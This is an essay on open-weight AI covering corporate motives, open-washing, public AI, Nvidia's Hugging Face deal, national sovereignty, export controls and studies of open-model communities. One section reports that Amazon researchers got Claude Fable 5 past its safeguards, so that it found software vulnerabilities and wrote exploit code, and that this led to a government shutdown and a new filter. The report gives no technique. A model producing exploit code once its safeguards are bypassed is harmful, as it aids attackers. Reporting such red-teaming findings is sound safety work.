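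Development frameworks, the libraries of ready-made code that programmers use to build models, were already open. Google released TensorFlow in 2015 and Meta released PyTorch in 2017. PyTorch now belongs to a foundation, but in 2023 three of its four lead contributors worked at Meta and the fourth had previously worked there. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that Meta could more easily bring outside developers' work into its products because PyTorch had become the industry standard and fitted Meta's systems. Students also learn to work the way Meta prefers.

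This is the weakest part of the critique. OpenAI builds its models with PyTorch, and Meta, which created PyTorch, can neither charge OpenAI for using it nor stop OpenAI from doing so. The sceptics could instead cite TensorFlow, which Google designed to run well on its own chips and therefore on the cloud service it sells.

Releasing the trained model shifts power more directly than releasing any other layer of an AI system. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for it, but someone posted a copy online a week later. Hobbyists immediately began improving it. In a leaked memo, a Google engineer called Meta the one clear winner because it had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor" on its own design. Widder and colleagues describe products built by fine-tuning as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", since a large company has already made the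 important choices about the underlying model.

That description was more accurate in 2023, when many projects had little alternative to Meta's models. Developers can now choose among models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, OpenAI and others, and can move a product from one to another. Moonshot is a start-up, yet its Kimi K3 model alarmed OpenAI's head of strategic futures. However, Moonshot ran short of computing power after the launch, which is the kind of dependence the sceptics describe.

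Finally, a company has to reach customers, and Whittaker stresses that open models do not challenge the large companies' distribution networks or their power to set standards. Google can offer an assistant to everyone who uses its search engine, while a start-up with an equally good model has to find its own users.

### Giving software away to gain power

A company that earns its money elsewhere may profit from giving a model away if the release mainly hurts companies that sell access to models. Widder and colleagues show that companies used such tactics long before the current AI boom. IBM put a billion dollars into Linux, partly to weaken Microsoft. Google gave away the Android operating system, which attracted developers, whose apps attracted customers. The European Commission later fined Google more than four billion euros for restricting competition, despite Android's open licence. The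 head of MongoDB, an open database, complained that cloud companies were capturing all the value and giving nothing back. Amazon later launched a paid cloud service that imitated MongoDB.

Open-washing means calling a system open to gain the reputation or legal advantage of openness while withholding what outsiders need. This is more deceptive than calling Linux or Android's core code open, since both were open. Sceptics cite Llama 2, for example, which Meta called open source despite its restrictive licence and undisclosed training data. Some other systems that companies described as open offered little more than a programming interface.

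The legal advantage of calling a model open source can be considerable. The EU's AI Act spares developers of open-source models some documentation duties unless the model poses what it calls a systemic risk. During the campaign for exemptions, Google warned of "a chilling effect on open collaboration", and the head of GitHub, which Microsoft owns, also spoke up for open-source developers. Lawmakers can limit abuse of the term by defining it. In 2025 the European Commission said that licences restricting use above a certain number of users do not qualify as open source, which is a problem for licences like Llama's.

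Zeerak Talat, a computer scientist, objected to exempting a model's original developer because the duties then fall on whoever turns the model into a product, which may be a much smaller company. a16z recommends a similar arrangement, but Talat thinks it lets the large developer escape its share of the work.

Microsoft also had an interest in the opposite argument. OpenAI, in which it had invested heavily, wanted licences for models well beyond those of the day, which would have burdened future challengers more than existing products. Widder and colleagues note that either outcome would have suited Microsoft. They think fears about the security of open models are justified, partly because people can easily fine-tune these models, but they ask why renting a similar model from Microsoft or Google would be safer. At least part of the answer is that a provider can close an abuser's account. Widder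 and colleagues also blame industry concentration for a race in which companies release products too early. They are therefore much more willing than a16z to require developers of open models to document their work and assess its risks.

An argument can be right even when a company benefits from it. Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group, has agreed with Zuckerberg about open models. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, helps explain such alliances. He uses the term "strategic market openness" for companies releasing models to win a contest for technological leadership. While they compete, other firms can still cut their costs, learn how the technology works and perhaps begin to catch up. If he is right, the sceptics are right about the companies' motive but somewhat underrate these benefits. The benefits would last only as long as the contest, though, because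 a company that won it would have less reason to share.

### Public AI

Joshua Tan and three co-authors try to remove that dependence on companies' motives. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, they argue that a model's weights aren't useful until someone supplies chips, further training and a usable product. They compare AI to a library whose books are free and belong to everyone, but which has grown so large that only people who can pay a private guide can find anything to read.

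They want public money for the stages that open-source projects struggle to afford. It would pay for running models as well as training them, and for collecting the questions and feedback that developers use to improve the next version. A company that runs a closed service gets this information from all its users, but with open models it is scattered among many hosts, so no open project can learn from all of it.

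The public would own or fund this infrastructure, and the models would be open. Governments, national laboratories, universities, public utilities and non-profits could host and govern them. Private companies would also commit to openness, safety and community control, voluntarily or because the law required it. Tan's group point to several existing arrangements. Japan's ABCI computing centre and Sweden's GPT-SW3 language model provide AI directly, India contracts private companies, and New York's Empire AI brings universities and other institutions together.

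More surprisingly, their list also includes China's close control of its AI companies. This arrangement is public in that the state is in charge, but citizens have little power over the state. Advocates of public AI need to say more clearly who would govern it, especially to people who share Gladstein's worries about dictators.

An essay from the AI Now Institute, which describes openness as a tool and not a cure, is more specific about safeguards. Governments would build public computing centres, support open datasets and fund university research on problems that the market neglects. Projects that receive public money would have to accept open licences and public oversight. The people an AI system affects would help choose its purpose, and the law would require audits. The essay also calls for much stronger enforcement of competition law, since a public alternative could otherwise lose to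 companies that control access to customers.

Neither proposal includes a budget, which is a serious omission, but existing projects give a rough sense of the cost. Foster cites reports that Meta's capital spending on AI was 60 to 65 billion dollars, around 400 times the funding promised for Ai2's open models for scientists. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Meta is also paying for data centres that serve billions of users. A public project could aim for useful models without trying to match the leaders.

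Running a service might be more affordable than the critics of public AI expect. Suppose it answered ten questions a day for each of 10 million people at a tenth of a cent per question:

10 million people × 10 questions × 365 days × $0.001 = $36.5 million a year

The price is an assumption, and an AI agent that works on a task for hours uses far more computing power than a short answer. But a medium-sized country could pay such a bill. Training a new model every year to keep people interested would probably cost the country more.

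Tan's group take seriously the objection that public bodies are slow, inefficient and easy for special interests to capture. They cite GPS, the internet and the Hubble Space Telescope as counterexamples. But Hubble also partly supports the objection, because it reached orbit years late with a misshapen mirror. After astronauts repaired it in 1993, it became one of the most productive scientific instruments ever built. Delay could do more harm to a language model, which may not find any users if it arrives three years late.

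Low demand is a risk even for models that arrive on time. In May 2025, people were downloading one of Meta's Llama models from Hugging Face about 6 million times a month, compared with 29,000 for an Olmo model of similar size. Tan's group take this as evidence that open projects need more money. It could also mean that most people don't value full openness much, in which case public money would have to fund a model that is better as well as more open.

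Public spending could also enrich the companies it is meant to restrain. Widder and colleagues observe that public computing programmes generally rent machines from large cloud companies. They name one exception, the French government's Jean Zay supercomputer, on which BigScience trained BLOOM. Tan's group acknowledge that Meta would benefit if taxpayers paid to run open models. A government that wants independence would need to own its machines, and it would probably still buy the chips from Nvidia.

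### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the site where most developers of open models share their work. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Jensen Huang (2026), Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, put the price at $12,930,300,000 and wrote that more than 18 million people used the site to share over 3 million models. *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the price was about 86 times Hugging Face's yearly revenue and almost twice what Nvidia had paid in its largest previous acquisition.

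Nvidia evidently wanted something other than that revenue. Hugging Face works with many cloud services and with chips that compete with Nvidia's, and Stanciuc considers this neutrality a big reason for its popularity. The purchase would give Nvidia, the dominant seller of AI chips, control of the site where many developers decide which model to use and where to run it.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer and that users could choose their own software, cloud provider and chips. He added that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to build on the site or deploy through it. Inside the Suits, a site that tracks executives' promises, reports in *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia also committed, in a filing with the American securities regulator, to keep the platform open, let people upload and download what they choose, and support other chipmakers.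 The filing omits the promise about not requiring Nvidia's hardware, which Huang made on the company's blog. As a statement to investors, the filing carries some legal weight, but it is not a contract with the site's users.

The main fear is that Nvidia will use Hugging Face against its competitors. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, explains that the US Justice Department is asking about this. Reuters' sources said officials wanted to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The department was already investigating how Nvidia sells its chips and whether it pressured buyers. Nvidia was also in talks to buy or invest more in Reflection AI, which makes open models.

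Nvidia's board accepted Jensen Huang's resignation on November 11 without giving a reason. Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026) described uncertainty about Nvidia's strategy, because Huang had actively defended open models. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, reaffirmed his own commitment to them. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and he returned to work on December 1.

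The purchase is not yet complete. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the companies still hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027 and needed regulators' approval. Delangue said the changes at Nvidia had not stopped the plan.

Each version of the argument about concentration implies a different prediction:

| Version | What should happen after the purchase | What would count against it |
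|---|---|---|
| Open models create rivals | If Nvidia favours its own products, developers copy their models to another site and leave | Nvidia favours its own products and hardly anyone leaves |
| Power lies in chips and distribution | Nvidia keeps the site open and grows stronger anyway, as more people run models on its chips | Competing chips gain ground among the site's users |
| Open models need public institutions | The promises last only while they suit Nvidia, unless a public body enforces them or runs an alternative | The site stays neutral for many years without outside pressure |

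Even if Nvidia keeps all of its promises, the sceptics could still be right. Nobody would have to use its chips, but new features might work on them first, or the site might offer them as the default. As a stricter test, Inside the Suits proposes checking a year after the purchase whether people can still upload, download and run a model built for AMD's or Intel's chips on equal terms.

The optimistic view of Hugging Face depends on how easily users can leave it. Copying a model's weights to another site is simple, but moving a community is harder because much software downloads models from Hugging Face automatically and developers go where other developers are. The obvious alternative, ModelScope, belongs to Alibaba, so users who switched would exchange one large technology company for another.

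Model developers probably have less to fear from Nvidia than rival chipmakers do. Nvidia sells more chips when people run more models, whoever made them, so it has a good reason to keep the site open to everyone's work but no such reason to help AMD. The Justice Department could require a binding commitment to treat other chips equally as a condition of approval. That commitment would do more for people who fear Nvidia's power than another 500 open models from the company.

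## National independence as a reason for openness

Advocates of digital sovereignty want a state or region to be able to run its digital systems without depending on foreign companies or governments, and many see open models as the cheapest way to do this. A European health ministry might be happy with an American supplier's prices and privacy policy and still not want its hospitals to depend on an American company. Foreign governments also have less reason to rely on Nvidia's promises about Hugging Face, because American officials can give Nvidia orders.

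The independence argument changes whom openness is meant to serve. Stallman's user and Thierer's entrepreneur both gain from being able to pick whichever model suits them, but a state may want them to pick differently. If a French hospital prefers a Chinese model because it is cheap and works well, the hospital's freedom to choose conflicts with France's independence. A state that wants independence also has no particular reason to let foreigners download its best models.

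Officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels can all praise openness while trying to reduce each other's influence. Speakers at a February 2026 panel argued that "open" stands in for broader values such as democratisation, participation and sovereignty, according to Digital Watch's *Global Perspectives on Openness and Trust in AI* (2026).

### How Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most powerful public model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted security partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access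 After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

The order restricted access by nationality rather than location, so it applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco but not to an American in Paris. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

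The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's tests showed that several less capable models could do the same, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which had not been shut down by any American order.

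On June 26 officials let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 they lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 with a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised American agencies expanded early access to future models that matter for national security. In the same weeks OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

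The Chinese company Zhipu launched its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and cited the order as evidence that customers cannot rely on American models. Its shares rose 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. A month later, Mitchell Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, made a similar argument for Europe in *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026). She argued that the quick reversal changed little, because people outside Europe had still shown that they could grant and withdraw access to the most capable systems.

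That conclusion is hard to dispute, but the damage was limited, partly by luck. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few customers had probably come to depend on it, and they could fall back on Anthropic's older models. The same order would have done much more harm if hospitals and banks had been using the model for a year.

Anthropic objected to how the government had acted. It accepts that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would give foreign customers more warning, but the American government would still make the decision.

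The episode also supports having a domestic supplier more strongly than it supports openness. A closed model that a French company ran in a French data centre would have kept working that Friday too. Open weights matter here because most countries have no such company, and downloading a foreign model is far cheaper than creating one.

### America's wish to supply the foundation

American supporters of this aim mostly want other countries to build on American models. A section of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-source and open-weight AI, partly because open models could become global standards in business and research.

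a16z explains how the influence is supposed to work. Start-ups and researchers tend to build on models that are cheap to obtain and easy to modify. Whoever supplies those models can affect the norms and incentives of everything built on them, so American leadership would put "American values" at the centre of AI. If most developers start from Chinese models instead, the United States loses that influence even while its closed models are the best in the world.

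The firm thinks this is already happening, and says that 80 percent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones. In its study with OpenRouter, open Chinese models accounted for as much as 30 percent of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face in January 2026. Baker reports that Chinese open-weight models made up 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, and that on July 14, 2026, the six most heavily used models on OpenRouter were all open models from Chinese firms.

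Each figure has limitations. The 80 percent figure excludes everyone who builds only on closed models. The 30 percent figure is a peak rather than an average, and OpenRouter's customers like to switch between models. Its traffic also excludes purchases made directly from OpenAI or Google. Download counts may include automated systems fetching the same file repeatedly.

People also repeat the numbers carelessly. In Surman (2026), *Mozilla President*, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, cites almost the same 30 percent figure from the same study but applies it to open models from every country. Still, several measures, though flawed, show Chinese companies leading in open models, which is the most important part of a16z's argument.

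Its claim about values is weaker. Developers can retrain a model, as Perplexity did with R1, so a supplier's influence is not fixed. Most probably won't, and the supplier's defaults will remain in their products. a16z stresses this influence when it asks for government support, but stresses the supplier's lack of control when it discusses liability. The two positions are compatible, since a supplier can influence products without controlling them, but the emphasis helps a16z's case each time.

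American start-ups have shown little interest in which country their models come from. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank, a Wilson Center fellow, describes how Lindy, which makes an AI assistant, replaced Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with DeepSeek V4 Flash to save money. Frank expects most of AI's economic value to come from applications, as he says it did with the internet, and wants American companies to have the cheapest good models to build on.

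His argument is also patriotic, but it can support using Chinese models, whereas a16z wants American models to displace them. Some politicians have gone further and proposed banning Chinese models, though he, a16z and these politicians can all say they want American leadership in AI.

### China's open releases and its draft export rules

Chinese developers have commercial reasons to publish weights, such as Moonshot's shortage of computing power. Their government is more interested in winning users abroad, especially in developing countries. Baker reports that in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for an international AI ecosystem that would encourage open source and serve the Global South. China also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, with 29 founding members and a headquarters in Shanghai.

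In September, Xi proposed an open-source AI zone to the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The summit's declaration did not include the proposal, and members agreed only on more general aims such as wider access to AI resources, according to AIthropology Lab's *खुला होना साझा होना नहीं है* (2026), whose Hindi title means roughly "being open is not being shared". China will chair the group in 2027 and can propose the zone again.

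The Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source: How Middle Powers Can Build Influence in the Age of AI* (2026) describes two ways in which free models could make their users dependent. "Vertical lock-in" means that a country adopts a model and then the clouds, chips and standards that go with it. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa. "Horizontal lock-in" means that a country's companies build so many products around one family of models that they cannot easily leave it. The think tank believes the American and Chinese governments both hope for this.

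By the summer of 2026, Chinese officials were also worried about what they might be giving away, and they discussed limiting foreign access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Industry participants reportedly warned them that tighter controls would slow innovation and reduce adoption abroad (TechRepublic, *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*).

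On October 16, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies and invited comments until November 15. In the meantime, companies have to register relevant exports. Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026) reports in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, that a large model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of several tests: at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, at least 2 trillion weights, or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

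Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the size limit, but the controls would not cover their published versions because the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit, but the exemption would not apply to it because it is closed.

The next big model is a harder case because nobody has published it yet. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that companies releasing AI technology as open source would qualify for automatic licences, granted almost as soon as they file. The spokesperson presented this as a way to encourage openness and said the controls should keep dangerous tools, such as systems that write malicious software, away from people who would misuse them. If the promise holds, little will change. But a developer of a restricted model would still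 have to file before publishing it, and officials could later decide to review applications instead of approving them automatically.

Strangely, a country that wants independence would face more restrictions under the draft if it ran a restricted Chinese model itself than if it relied on servers in China. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. A foreign ministry would therefore need the Chinese government's approval to run an unpublished Chinese model in its own building, but not to send its questions to a company's servers in China.

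The American order against Fable 5, by contrast, cut foreigners off from a service. In January 2025, Biden administration officials had explicitly exempted open weights from a new export rule because they judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. The two governments therefore restrict different things, but weights that are already public largely escape both sets of restrictions.

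### Europe and the middle powers

The European Commission announced its European Technological Sovereignty Package in early June 2026, days before Anthropic switched off Fable 5. The package's Open Source Strategy promotes open-source technology in public administration and critical infrastructure and tries to build up a European community of developers.

Surman wants to extend this into a coalition of middle powers, meaning countries with significant technical ability but no realistic chance of matching the United States or China. He cites Canada's national AI strategy, which prioritizes open source, along with a British fund for open-source developers and interest from Germany and Japan. He hopes these countries can together offer an alternative to Silicon Valley and China's laboratories.

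The growing use of open models encourages him, but if a16z is right about the study they both cite, much of that growth was in the use of Chinese models, so people who switch to open models are not necessarily joining his coalition.

The Tony Blair Institute's advice also weighs against building a European or Canadian rival to Kimi. It advises middle powers not to spend public money on building national language models from scratch, because these models fall behind quickly and most of AI's value comes from applying it. It recommends that governments instead adapt existing open models, maintain the software around them, prepare good datasets and use public purchasing to avoid relying on one vendor.

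Ukraine is doing something like this with a national language model, for which it chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the basis. In a foreword to the institute's paper, Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, writes that "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". A country at war has good reason to take the best model it can get now. But the underlying model still comes from an American company, and Ukrainian engineers cannot tell from its weights how Google trained it.

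Baker thinks this missing knowledge matters more than the institute allows. Under an open licence, Europeans may continue developing a model after its original developer stops, which programmers call forking it. People who helped build the model would know how to do that, but those who only downloaded it would have little of the experience needed, even if they ran it on European machines. She therefore wants any government that adopts an open model developed in private to have an exit plan.

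Baker also suggests that the EU should fund only open-source AI projects that meet at least the Open Source Initiative's definition. A project like Ukraine's would have trouble qualifying, since Google has not published everything needed to train Gemma from scratch. A city that wants an assistant for parking permits next year should probably follow the institute's recommendation, but Baker is more convincing about national security, where she says officials may need to understand every aspect of a model.

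Private companies also sell openness to governments as independence. On October 6, 2026, the French company Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month, so that companies and public bodies could run AI under their own policies. It had not yet said which licence would apply. AIthropology Lab's *Autonomy, for whom?* (2026) contrasts this offer with a conference in Athens the same week, where "autonomy" meant a community's ability to decide together about its infrastructure. Running Mistral's model gives a ministry more control over its supplier, but may not give people claiming benefits any more control over the ministry.

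Franco Giandana Gigena of Access Now, an international digital-rights group, calls openness a path to long-term independence, by which he means people's agency over AI rather than a nation's independence (Giandana Gigena, 2026, *Openness in AI development*). He adds that developers gather data from the web without compensating the communities that look after it (Giandana Gigena, 2026, *Gobernanza de datos en la era de la inteligencia artificial*). The developers of a national model could easily do the same. If New Zealand's government had trained a model on Te Hiku Media's recordings without asking, the country would have become more independent of Silicon Valley, but Māori speakers would still have lost control of their data.

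### How much independence a download provides

Suppose Portugal's tax office downloads a Chinese model and runs it in Lisbon to sort letters from taxpayers. The developer cannot recall the copy, and no order from the Chinese government can switch it off. Taxpayers' letters stay in the building. The office is much safer than it would be renting the same model, but it still depends on foreigners in several ways:

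| | Rented foreign model | Downloaded foreign model | Model trained at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a foreign government cut it off? | Yes, possibly within hours | Not once the country has a copy | Not directly |
| Who can read the questions? | The provider, and any officials who can compel it | Whoever runs the computers | Whoever runs the computers |
| Where do better versions come from? | The provider | The foreign developer, if it keeps publishing | Domestic developers, if someone keeps paying them |
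| Who designs the chips? | Usually a foreign company | Usually a foreign company | Usually a foreign company |
| Whose political choices does it reflect? | The provider's | The foreign developer's, unless someone changes them | The domestic developer's, and perhaps the government's |

Updates matter most where the work keeps changing. The tax office could sort letters with the same model for years, but a national cybersecurity agency would need newer models because attackers would be using them. After China's export talks began, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* concluded that Chinese open models would not disappear soon, but that it was no longer safe to assume every future release would be open. Even a country that trains its own model usually needs foreign chips, so a ban on chip exports could stop it from training the next one.

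Political content is harder to assess because it is built into the weights. Running R1 in Lisbon would not remove its censorship. Portuguese engineers could retrain it and test it with questions about subjects they expect it to avoid. But they are less likely to find a slant they didn't think to look for, and they don't have the training data to search. American models pose the same problem for Portugal, particularly if a16z succeeds in spreading American values through them.

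Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* argues that Europeans who adopt Chinese open models uncritically are substituting one dependency for another. That is true, but depending on a closed American service is much riskier, because its customers could lose access at any moment. If cut off, users of a downloaded Chinese model would keep the model and lose only future improvements, which would give them months or years to find a replacement. They would still be far from sovereign, but much better off than Fable 5's customers were on June 12.

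### Open to whom

Advocates of national independence are usually satisfied with a model's weights and a dependable licence, though security agencies may also want its training data. They differ more from other camps in the limits they accept. They object to a shutdown ordered by a foreign government but may welcome an export licence, a purchasing preference or a ban imposed by their own government.

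The software-freedom camp cannot agree to a licence reserved for Europeans, because the Open Source Initiative's rule against discriminating between persons or groups would disqualify it. A researcher in Nigeria gains nothing from a European model that only Europeans may download, however open it is inside the EU.

Each government also has a reason to want openness mainly from the others. A country gets cheap models when foreigners publish theirs, and may keep an advantage by withholding its own. If every government acted on this reasoning, there would soon be no new models to download. The main thing preventing this at the moment is competition for users, since a country gains no influence over foreigners through a model they cannot obtain. The American and Chinese governments therefore have a reason to tolerate open releases while they compete, though it is weakest for models so capable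 that the governments would rather keep them to themselves.

A country's independence can also mean less freedom for its people. Gladstein's dissident in Iran needs a model that her own government does not control. If that government trained a national model, required everyone to use it and blocked foreign ones, it would have achieved digital sovereignty, but she would be better off with a foreign model on a memory stick.

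## How the camps combine: two studies and the open letter of July 2026

The views described so far come mostly from essays, licences and policy papers, whose writers had good reason to make their positions look consistent. People who use open models but don't write about them may think quite differently. Two groups of researchers looked for less polished opinions and presented their results at the same conference in Montreal in June 2026. They found many of the disagreements that separate the camps, but also people who combined views from several camps.

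### A workshop that did not seek agreement

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day workshop about responsible openness. The organisers listed 88 people and found 12 more through nominations, and 75 registered. Of those 75, 41 worked at universities, 15 for non-profits and other civil-society groups, 11 in industry, seven in government and one at a foundation.

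After a day of talks, participants worked in the same groups of seven to nine for three sessions. They first imagined the world they would like to live in a decade later and AI's role in it. Then they proposed actions that might lead there, and finally listed research questions. They wrote their ideas on sticky notes and sorted them into clusters. The researchers later searched the notes and discussion records for recurring themes and conflicts.

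The groups imagined similar worlds, with widely shared prosperity, respect for human rights and people in control of their own data. But they proposed different actions. Coleman had found the reverse among free-software developers, who shared a practice but disagreed about its purpose.

Smith and colleagues describe four tensions, the first of which is whether openness is an end or a means. One group wrote "open = unbiased", as if publishing a model made it fair, while other participants valued openness only where it served another aim, such as equality. The notes also included a "safe harbor for open developers" and liability for harms that developers could have foreseen. Smith and colleagues associate the safe harbour with valuing openness for its own sake. That seems doubtful, because a16z wants similar protection as a means to cheaper AI and more start-ups.

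Participants also differed over whether to expand openness or to make it useful to more people. A government could pay for another large open model, or for teaching and technical support to help more people use existing ones. Both would be worthwhile, but they compete for the same money. Some participants preferred small models built for a particular purpose.

The sharpest contradiction was over whether openness should be mandatory. One group wrote both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Te Hiku Media would agree with the second note. Thierer would reject the first, since a law that forces companies to publish their models restricts them as much as a law that forbids them to publish.

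The last tension was over whether openness is enough to spread power or whether it also matters who builds and governs the models. Mozilla and its critics have the same argument about large technology companies.

Smith and colleagues seldom saw these tensions as open disagreements, and usually found them by noticing proposals that could not easily coexist, sometimes from people at the same table. The workshop is therefore better evidence that there are rival commitments than that there are rival groups of people. Someone can want compulsory openness when thinking about Google, and exceptions when thinking about a small community's recordings, without noticing the conflict.

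The paper is weaker evidence that the disagreements exist outside commentators' descriptions, because several of those commentators took part in the workshop. Steen-James of the Open Source Initiative and Widder, the critic of large technology companies, both participated and are among the paper's 23 authors. Mozilla helped to pay for the workshop. Most participants lived in the United States, and the researcher who led the analysis had also helped to run the event. The organisers chose not to steer the groups towards consensus, which let minority views survive but also made disagreement more likely. None of the four tensions involves national rivalry, a major concern for a16z and governments. This may reflect who was invited more than the wider debate, as 11 participants came from industry and seven from government.

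### Purists and pragmatists on r/LocalLLaMA

The second study, *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026), analysed existing forum discussions instead of inviting participants. The researchers collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run language models on their own machines. The data cover March 2023, just after Meta's first LLaMA model appeared, to the end of January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1.

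That was far too much to read, so they used software to group similar posts into 56 topics and chose the 23 most relevant to their questions. They took the posts with the most comments in those topics, discarded some off-topic ones, and closely analysed 134 posts and 2,270 comments. One researcher did all the coding and discussed the interpretation with the others.

Some members were purists about the term "open source" but disagreed about what it requires. Some wanted developers to release the weights, code and training data so that other people could rebuild the model, which is close to the Free Software Foundation's position. Others reasoned from ordinary software licences, which do not require a program's icons and other artwork to be open as long as users can substitute their own. If weights are like artwork, a company could publish the code that runs the model, keep the weights secret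 and still call the system open source, which is a good reason to doubt the comparison.

Pragmatists cared more about what they could do with a release. One called the source of a language model "economically useless", because hardly anybody could afford to retrain the model, whereas anyone with a suitable computer could use the weights. Others pointed out that the commercial limits in licences like Llama's would never affect them. Some were grateful to Meta and thought critics should remember that it owed them nothing.

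Their reasons for using open models came from several camps. Members complained that companies had changed closed models without warning and broken their work. One used AI in therapy and needed to keep patients' information on a local machine. Many resented models refusing their requests, and one compared a heavily restricted model to a knife too dull to cut. They tended to see regulation as a way for large companies to capture the market. They also had little patience with warnings about misuse, because they thought bad actors would exist whatever models were available.

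Members reached different conclusions about whether running models on their own computers saved money. One calculated that processing 8 billion tokens at home had used $20 of electricity, while the cheapest online provider would have charged $400. Another worked out that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it cost less than OpenAI's models.

These members would fit badly into any single camp. A typical pragmatist might share Gladstein's concern for privacy and Thierer's suspicion of regulators, judge models by usefulness as Raymond would, and not object to Meta's motives. Lee and colleagues found that members knew companies released models for commercial advantage and did not mind as long as both sides benefited. Some members earned money themselves by adapting open models for businesses.

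The study cannot show how many members held each view. The most-commented posts probably contain more argument than ordinary ones, and people who dislike running their own models seldom join a forum about it. The data also ends before Chinese developers took the lead in open models. Still, the forum is a better place than the workshop to test whether ordinary users have these disagreements, and most of the disagreements do appear there. The main exception is national independence, which Lee and colleagues do not report as a motive; they use "sovereignty" to mean an individual's control over a computer.

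### The arguments in the letter

Because people mix their commitments in this way, an organiser can recruit many of them with one document that offers something to each. Twenty-five companies and organisations published such a document, an open letter to American policymakers, on July 24, 2026. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, Chinese open-weight models had surged in popularity, the Trump administration was debating how to respond, and officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying American models.

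Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, who challenged the belief that software advances only under tight control. The pioneer of that decade was Stallman, who rejects the name "open source". The signatories praise what his movement produced but don't mention the freedom he meant it to provide.

They define open-weight models as those "that anyone can download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". This definition covers most of the four freedoms, but omits the freedom to pass on copies. They make five main arguments, and each would appeal to a different mixture of camps.

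On access, they argue that start-ups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. This resembles the case Raymond made to executives in 1998, and it also suits the entrepreneurs whom Thierer and a16z want to protect.

The letter's signatories add that competition among developers, clouds, chipmakers and applications will lower prices and keep the gains from AI from concentrating in a few hands. This argument appeals to opponents of concentrated corporate power, but Widder and colleagues would point out that releasing model weights does little to create competition in chips, and that the dominant chipmaker signed the letter.

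The argument about control comes closest to software freedom. An organisation that has the weights can keep its data, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one provider. This is the letter's best argument, because these benefits follow directly from having a copy. The shutdown of Fable 5 six weeks earlier had shown what customers without a copy could lose. However, the beneficiaries are nearly always organisations, such as a hospital choosing what to buy. The letter barely addresses Gladstein's dissident, who needs a model that no organisation controls.

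On security, the signatories concede that developers cannot recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find weaknesses in open models. Scientists and civil libertarians both make versions of this argument. The comparison with open-source software is less convincing. A programmer can fix a faulty line of code and send everyone the correction, but researchers who find a dangerous ability in a model cannot point to the line that causes it, and people who already have the weights can ignore any safer version.

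Their last argument is that American leadership depends more on spreading AI through factories, farms and classrooms than on owning the best model, though they never mention China.

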